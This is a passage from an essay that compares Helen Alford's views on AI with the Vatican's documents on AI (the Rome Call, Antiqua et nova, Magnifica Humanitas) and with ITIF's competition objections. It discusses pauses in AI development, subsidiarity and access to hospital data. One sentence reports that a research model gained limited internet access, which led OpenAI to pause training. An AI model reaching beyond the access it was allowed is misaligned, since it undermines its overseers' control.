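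The first example is possible, but there is little evidence for it. Histories of the human development report usually credit Mahbub ul Haq, the Pakistani economist who led it, and Amartya Sen, whose work on people's capabilities gave it much of its theory. Haq's circle was also working on the idea before the encyclical appeared. A 1985 meeting in Istanbul led to the book *Human Development: The Neglected Dimension* (1986). Popes had been arguing since the 1960s that development means more than economic growth, and the encyclical could have made the idea more respectable, but it did not start the project.

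Her claim about the Sustainable Development Goals is much weaker. A UN working group proposed seventeen goals in July 2014, eleven months before Francis published *Laudato Si'*, and governments adopted seventeen goals on the same themes in September 2015. Francis spoke at the UN that day, which must have helped the occasion, but the content was already largely settled.

Paris is a better case. Francis said in January 2015 that he wanted the encyclical out in time to contribute to the negotiations, and it gave delegates a moral argument that many welcomed. But governments had agreed in 2011 to reach a deal by 2015, and the United States and China had announced their joint position in November 2014. Li, Hilgard and colleagues (2016), in *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?*, found that Americans who had heard of the encyclical were more politically divided over climate change than those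 who had not. "Crucial" is therefore too strong a word for the encyclical's role, and not everyone recognises it as such.

The same caution applies to AI. Religion Watch's *Catholicism’s global reach and universalist message suited to AI challenges?* (2026) describes how Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*, positions the Church as an influential player in the debate. It is unclear whether governments will write different rules because of it. The evidence from 2015 suggests that a pope can help most when negotiations are already under way.

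### A pause for society to learn

In March 2023 Elon Musk and others asked AI laboratories in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. When de Carvalho asked how the Church and the Academy could respond, Alford described conversations at the Vatican, including the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a declaration that Microsoft and other companies had signed. She took no position on the letter.

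In the December 2024 podcast, Alford said that society as a whole needs to understand much more about AI and that this takes time, so "insofar as a pause could be used for that", it would be a very good thing. She connected this with an older idea of a human-centred economy, in which growth is not an end in itself.

The French university UCLy, in a profile first posted in June 2026, writes that "according to Helen Alford" the question is not whether to "stop" AI, since "there is no turning back", but what technological development should be for. This need not contradict her support for a pause, because a pause is temporary, and someone who thinks AI is here to stay can still want a year to think about it. Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Stop AI* likewise treats Stop AI and Pause AI as separate movements. The profile is also poor evidence that she has changed her mind, since the wording is the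 university's and the surrounding passage closely follows her 2023 interview.

"No turning back" seems to conflict with Alford's insistence that technology is a choice. The most natural reading is that nobody can undo the invention, but people can still decide what to build next. Her keynote lecture at UCLy in Lyon on 15 October 2026 may have clarified this, but no text or report of it appears to be public. CBCEW printed only extracts from the 50-minute podcast, so she may have said more in the full recording about how long a pause should last and who should impose it.

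Her reason for a pause differs from the main one in 2026, which is safety. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, opposes a general pause but wants governments to have the power to block risky training. He also wants a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is used to help build the next one (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, November 2026). Evaluators could learn a lot about a model in that time, but a society could not. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access (*Managing frontier AI risk*, November 2026). Its engineers could use such a break to improve containment, but the public had little chance to learn anything from it, so it would hardly meet Alford's condition.

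David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules for their own benefit (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). Alford has reason to take this seriously, because the companies she accuses of profiting from AI's existing path could end up setting the pace for everyone. Opponents also argue that a pause in one country would let laboratories elsewhere catch up and would delay useful tools, including better versions of the medical systems she praises.

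Another objection to a pause follows from her own theory. She blames investment for the direction AI has taken, and a pause alone would not change what anyone invests in. When it ended, companies would still have the same reasons to replace skilled workers. A pause would help only if governments used the time to change those reasons, for example by funding the kind of AI she wants or taxing labour less.

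Her point about time nevertheless has some merit. England's rules on AI and pupils' cognitive development came more than three years after ChatGPT's release. Institutions do learn, but slowly, and the product has usually changed by then. A pause would serve her purpose best if it stopped the training of new models but left current ones in use, because schools cannot learn much about an AI tutor without pupils using it.

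## How her views compare with the Vatican's documents on AI

Alford's interviews leave out much of what a government would need to know, such as what to do about concentrated power. Between 2020 and 2026 the Vatican produced three documents on AI that go into more detail: a pledge for companies and other organisations, a note by two departments, and an encyclical. They differ greatly in authority, and there is no evidence that Alford drafted any of them. She told de Carvalho in 2023 that a group from across the Holy See was working on AI, but did not say whether she belonged to it.

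Comparing Alford's views with the Vatican's documents requires two principles she hardly uses, subsidiarity and the universal destination of goods. She bases her case about AI on the common good and solidarity, and she names neither of the other two principles in the 2023 interview, her fullest account of technology. Connecting them to her views on AI is therefore an inference from the tradition she works in. The inference is fairly safe, because she complains that in technocentric development one group takes the benefit, which violates the universal destination of goods, and everyone else has to adapt to decisions made far above them, which violates subsidiarity.

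### The Rome Call

The Pontifical Academy for Life, a separate body from Alford's that works mainly on bioethics, launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics in February 2020. Microsoft, IBM and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) signed it. *The Call*, on the Rome Call for AI Ethics website, lists six principles that signatories promise to follow. People must be able to understand AI systems (transparency), the systems must not discriminate (inclusion), and someone must always take responsibility for what a machine does (accountability). The systems must also not follow or create biases (impartiality), they must be reliable, and they must be secure and respect privacy.

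The pledge is voluntary and has no legal force, and Catholics do not have to accept it as teaching. Fortune (2020) expected critics to find it vague, impractical and lacking in ways to enforce it, and noted that Google, Amazon and Facebook were absent from the launch. The pledge is vague, since "AI must be reliable" does not specify how often a system may fail. Nobody can yet fully explain how a large language model arrives at an answer, so a company that signs the Call and sells such a model has to read the first principle loosely.

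But according to Catholic News Agency, the Call also asked for "new forms of regulation" to promote transparency and compliance with ethical principles, especially for facial recognition.

The Call comes closest to the universal destination of goods in the longer wording of its inclusion principle. *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome* has designers consider everyone's needs "so that everyone can benefit". On the first anniversary of the signing, the head of the FAO, Qu Dongyu, went further and said that all people "have the right to benefit from an ethical AI". This is a much bigger commitment than the companies' promise to consider people's needs, because a right means somebody has a duty to supply the benefit.

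In 2023 Alford mentioned the Call as one example among "a lot of dialogues", noting that big corporations had signed it and that the Academy for Life was now inviting other religions to do so. She neither praised nor criticised its content. She would presumably like the sponsors' hope that technology will serve human creativity and not gradually replace it, but the six principles mostly don't address her main concern. Suppose a warehouse uses software to tell its staff which shelf to walk to and how many seconds they have. The software could be explainable, unbiased, reliable and secure, with a named manager responsible for it, and the job could still be as empty as the one in Rosenbrock's light-bulb factory. The warehouse would have trouble meeting only the second half of the longer inclusion principle, that people should have the best possible conditions "to express themselves and develop".

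### *Antiqua et nova*

The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* deals with work directly. Two departments, the Dicasteries for the Doctrine of the Faith and for Culture and Education, issued this note on 28 January 2025, two weeks after Pope Francis approved it. In 2023, Alford had pointed to the culture and education department as a place where the Vatican talks to AI specialists.

The doctrine department normally publishes notes to correct errors or to reaffirm a teaching that people doubt. *AI and the Vatican* points out that this one has a different purpose. The note mostly explains how human intelligence differs from AI, then gives advice on particular fields. The pope's approval gives it more weight than the Rome Call or a scholar's opinion, but it is still the departments' text and ranks below an encyclical.

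Paragraph 67 of the note is very close to Alford's views. The departments write that AI often forces workers "to adapt to the speed and demands of machines", when designers should have made machines to support workers, and that current approaches can "deskill" people and leave them with rigid, repetitive tasks. Alford had made the point about skill in her podcast a month earlier. The similarity does not suggest that she helped write the note, since the idea was already in *Laborem Exercens* in 1981 and is common among people who study factories.

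The departments do not share her explanation. Alford blames a long history of investment in one kind of machine. The departments give no such history in the note, and they waver between blaming design and blaming use. In paragraph 40, they write that AI can serve good or bad ends like any other human product, so judging it means looking at how people direct and use it. In paragraph 41, they add that products also reflect the worldview of the people who develop, own, use and regulate them, which is much closer to Alford's view. In paragraph 110, they call for people to evaluate individual applications in particular contexts. That is less ambitious than her theory but easier to apply to something like a diagnostic system, whose effect on doctors depends on how a hospital uses it.

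The documents also take a position on a case that Alford leaves open, in which a machine working alone does better than a doctor. Paragraph 74 requires that decisions about a patient's treatment stay with a human being and "never be delegated to AI". The documents base this on responsibility and the relationship between patient and carer, not on preserving the doctor's skill. AI may help with diagnosis (paragraph 72), so a doctor could accept a machine's finding and then decide what to do about it. This leaves open what a doctor should do when the machine disagrees with her and is usually right.

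The departments also hope that AI will bring good care to isolated people, but they object to leaving patients to interact with a machine instead of a person. In a village with no doctor, a patient's only alternative to the machine might be no care.

The Vatican's documents clearly describe the problem of concentrated power over AI but say little about how to remedy it. They warn that a few companies control mainstream AI applications and could use them to manipulate opinion (paragraph 53), and that those companies could capture the value AI creates, leaving little for the businesses that use it (paragraph 64). They call for regulation that keeps every legal entity accountable for its use of AI "and all its consequences" (paragraph 46), and for regulators to watch for excessive surveillance (paragraph 93). They do not discuss breaking companies up or building public alternatives.

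Subsidiarity appears twice. Paragraph 110 states that individual users, families, civil society, companies, governments and international organisations should all "work at their proper levels". This principle is hard to disagree with, but it is also hard to apply because the proper level is difficult to determine. For example, a parent can decide whether a ten-year-old has a chatbot but cannot test what it will tell the child.

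The sections on the economy and healthcare do not name the universal destination of goods, but the departments reason in a similar way. In paragraph 76 they warn of "medicine for the rich", in which AI improves preventive care for people who already have good care, while others struggle to get any.

Alford appears to have made no public comment on *Antiqua et nova*. She could agree with most of it, including the warning in paragraph 82 about systems that give students answers, which is close to the idea of a bicycle for the mind. One difference is that paragraph 55 defines the common good by the Second Vatican Council's formula about social conditions, whereas she and Ambrus start from the shared fulfilment those conditions are meant to serve.

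### *Magnifica Humanitas*

Leo XIV chose the date of his encyclical to recall *Rerum Novarum*. He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of that letter, and the Vatican released it ten days later (Holy See Press Office, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). Popes usually leave the presentation of an encyclical to cardinals, but Leo presented this one himself, to an audience that included Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic (Wikipedia, *Magnifica Humanitas*).

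An encyclical carries much more authority than the other two documents, and Catholics are supposed to take its moral teaching seriously even where they find it uncomfortable. Its claims about markets do not carry the same authority, so a Catholic economist who thinks the pope has misjudged how much competition there is between AI companies can say so in good conscience.

*Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026) has separate sections on the universal destination of goods and subsidiarity. Leo defines subsidiarity in paragraph 68 and keeps its traditional use, which is to stop the state from absorbing individuals and families. He also applies it to companies. Some platforms decide who gets access, who is visible, how people interact and what economic opportunities they have. Leo argues that under subsidiarity nobody should impose such decisions "from above in an opaque and unilateral manner".

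This extends the principle. For example, a family restaurant might get most of its orders through a delivery app. If the company changes its ranking formula and the restaurant drops from the first screen to the fourth, the owners do not know why, cannot appeal and have no other way to reach those customers. The government is not involved, but a large body has taken over a decision that matters greatly to a small one. Subsidiarity in Leo's sense would at least require the company to explain the formula and give restaurants some say before changing it. It would not require the restaurants to write the formula themselves, since each would probably put itself first.

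Leo also writes of "the new monopolies of AI" and of "freeing technology from monopolistic control". He says nobody can now rely solely on the market's invisible hand, and he wants regulatory tools that can curb "the distorting effects of technological power". *The Vatican’s “AI Monopolies” Talk Risks Encouraging Bad Tech Policy*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), criticized these lines in particular in the week of the release.

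The encyclical is considerably more definite about companies than Alford has been. She and Leo both think the value of technology depends on the purposes it serves, and both object when a few people set those purposes for everyone. But in her interviews she hopes executives will ask their engineers for something better, while Leo assumes some executives will have to be forced to. Acemoglu thought even the encyclical did not go far enough.

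Alford does not seem to have commented publicly on the encyclical either. Wikipedia lists her Academy as a member of a Vatican commission on AI that Leo approved in May 2026, so she may have some influence on what follows, though there is no evidence that she sits on the commission herself.

### Who decides about a hospital's records

Theologians developed the universal destination of goods with things like land and grain in mind. If one family owns a field, another cannot plant it, so the principle limits how much an owner may keep from people in need. Computing power is similar, because two laboratories cannot use the same chip for the same hour. Data is different because a company can share a dataset and still have it, which weakens its reasons for refusing. But data such as medical records also describes particular people, who may have good reasons for not wanting it shared. *Antiqua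 et nova* warns in paragraph 90 that data about a person can amount to power over that person.

The Vatican has a practical interest in AI. Catholic News Agency reported that, in the week of the Rome Call's launch, the Holy See's Bambino Gesù children's hospital in Rome announced that it would work with IBM on a clinical database using AI.

In a hypothetical case, forty hospitals keep their records on one company's system, under a contract that lets the company train AI on those records. Together the hospitals treat 600 children with a rare kidney disease, about 15 per hospital, which is too few for any one hospital to learn much from. The company uses all 600 cases to build a model that predicts which children's kidneys will fail. It charges €200,000 a year per hospital for the model, which only the larger hospitals can afford.

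The company currently decides everything and takes most of the financial benefit, and both principles count against this. The universal destination of goods means that the company may earn a return on its work, but may not price out children whose records helped to build the model. The principle also covers children in poorer countries who contributed no records. Subsidiarity means that families and hospitals should have a say in how the company uses the records, and that a government should step in where a small hospital is too weak to negotiate.

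The two principles conflict once the hospitals have that say. Suppose ten of them distrust the company and withdraw their records. The model now has 450 cases to learn from and predicts less well, and it may do worst for the sort of children those ten hospitals treat. If everyone's benefit matters most, there is a case for a law that puts all the records into a national pool, even if some hospitals object. But the ten should be free to leave if it matters more that smaller bodies run their own affairs, even though the model will then predict less well for children elsewhere.

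A sensible law could reduce the conflict by setting separate rules for the records and the models trained on them. Patients and hospitals would control who may train on the records, and anyone who trained a model on them would have to license it at a price small hospitals can afford. Engineers can also send the model to each hospital for training so that the records never leave, which might persuade some of the ten to stay. But some would still refuse, and a government would then have to decide whether getting 150 children's records justifies overriding them. Neither principle ranks above the other, so the answer depends on how serious the disease is and how good the hospitals' reasons are.

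Alford's own test is whether a technology supports life and "the goodness of creation as a whole". That test would probably count against the licence fee. It is less useful for the ten hospitals, because it concerns what a technology does, not who should decide about it.

### The competition objection

ITIF is a Washington think tank on technology policy that has received funding from large technology companies, so it has some interest in the outcome, but its arguments still need an answer. It says it is "very difficult to identify any AI monopolies whatsoever". It argues that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek compete well with Google, Meta and Alibaba without the incumbents' huge stores of data. Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete in cloud computing, with IBM and Oracle behind them, and even Nvidia, whose chips have given it an edge, faces rivals such as AMD. ITIF adds that size can be useful,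 because one enormous data centre costs less per customer to run than fifty small ones, and a company that spends billions designing a chip needs to sell a great many.

ITIF is largely right about AI models themselves. A customer who dislikes one chatbot can switch to another in a few minutes, and DeepSeek publishes models that anyone with suitable hardware can run. Its case is weaker further down the supply chain, since OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on Microsoft, Amazon and Google for money and computing capacity. Still, "monopolies" is a careless word for a market in which several companies are spending heavily to overtake each other.

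The encyclical's best reply is Leo's description of companies that have "de facto power over the conditions of everyday life", since a company can have such power without being a monopoly. Ten firms may compete to sell software that sorts job applications, but they compete to please the employer, and the applicant does not choose which one is used. A restaurant could in theory join another delivery app, but its customers are on the one it already uses. ITIF accepts part of this, since it reads Leo's passage on platforms as a demand that businesses respect the law and the common good, not as a condemnation of size. The two sides therefore disagree less about company size than about whether competition will protect people who are not the customer.

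ITIF also argues from the Church's own tradition, but less convincingly. It claims that the Church has traditionally used subsidiarity to limit the state, not private power. That fairly describes the Church's emphasis, but when Pius XI defined the principle in *Quadragesimo Anno* (1931), he protected smaller groups against any "greater and higher association", which can include a company. ITIF also reads the encyclical's phrase "a certain monopoly privilege" as praise for privileged firms. Pius was describing how the Italian state recognized a single official union to represent workers or employers in each trade, and he went on to report fears that the state was taking over too much.

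Its quotation from John Paul II's *Centesimus Annus* (1991) stops halfway through the passage. He wrote that the state should create favourable conditions for free economic activity, which he connected with subsidiarity. In the next sentence, he added that it should also act directly, out of solidarity, to defend the weakest and limit the freedom of those who set working conditions. Alford's emphasis on solidarity fits that second sentence well.

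The objection to international rules raises a fair question about why national laws would not be enough. The phrase ITIF quotes comes from paragraph 155, where Leo is discussing protections for workers. National laws may not be enough there because, if one country raises the pay of people who label data for AI companies, the companies can move the work to a country that does not. Subsidiarity seems to permit a higher body to help in this case. An international body that decided how schools use chatbots would be harder to justify.

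ITIF's last argument is that the pope has spoken too soon. *Rerum Novarum* followed more than a century of industrial development, while AI is changing so fast that regulators may aim at the wrong thing. *Antiqua et nova* takes a somewhat similar view, since it expects responses to follow as the effects of AI become clearer. Alford's theory gives a reason to act sooner. If investors settle the direction of a technology early, then by the time its effects are obvious, the machines are in place and changing them is expensive. When Leo XIII wrote *Rerum Novarum* in 1891, most of Britain's hand-loom weavers had already been out of their trade for a generation.
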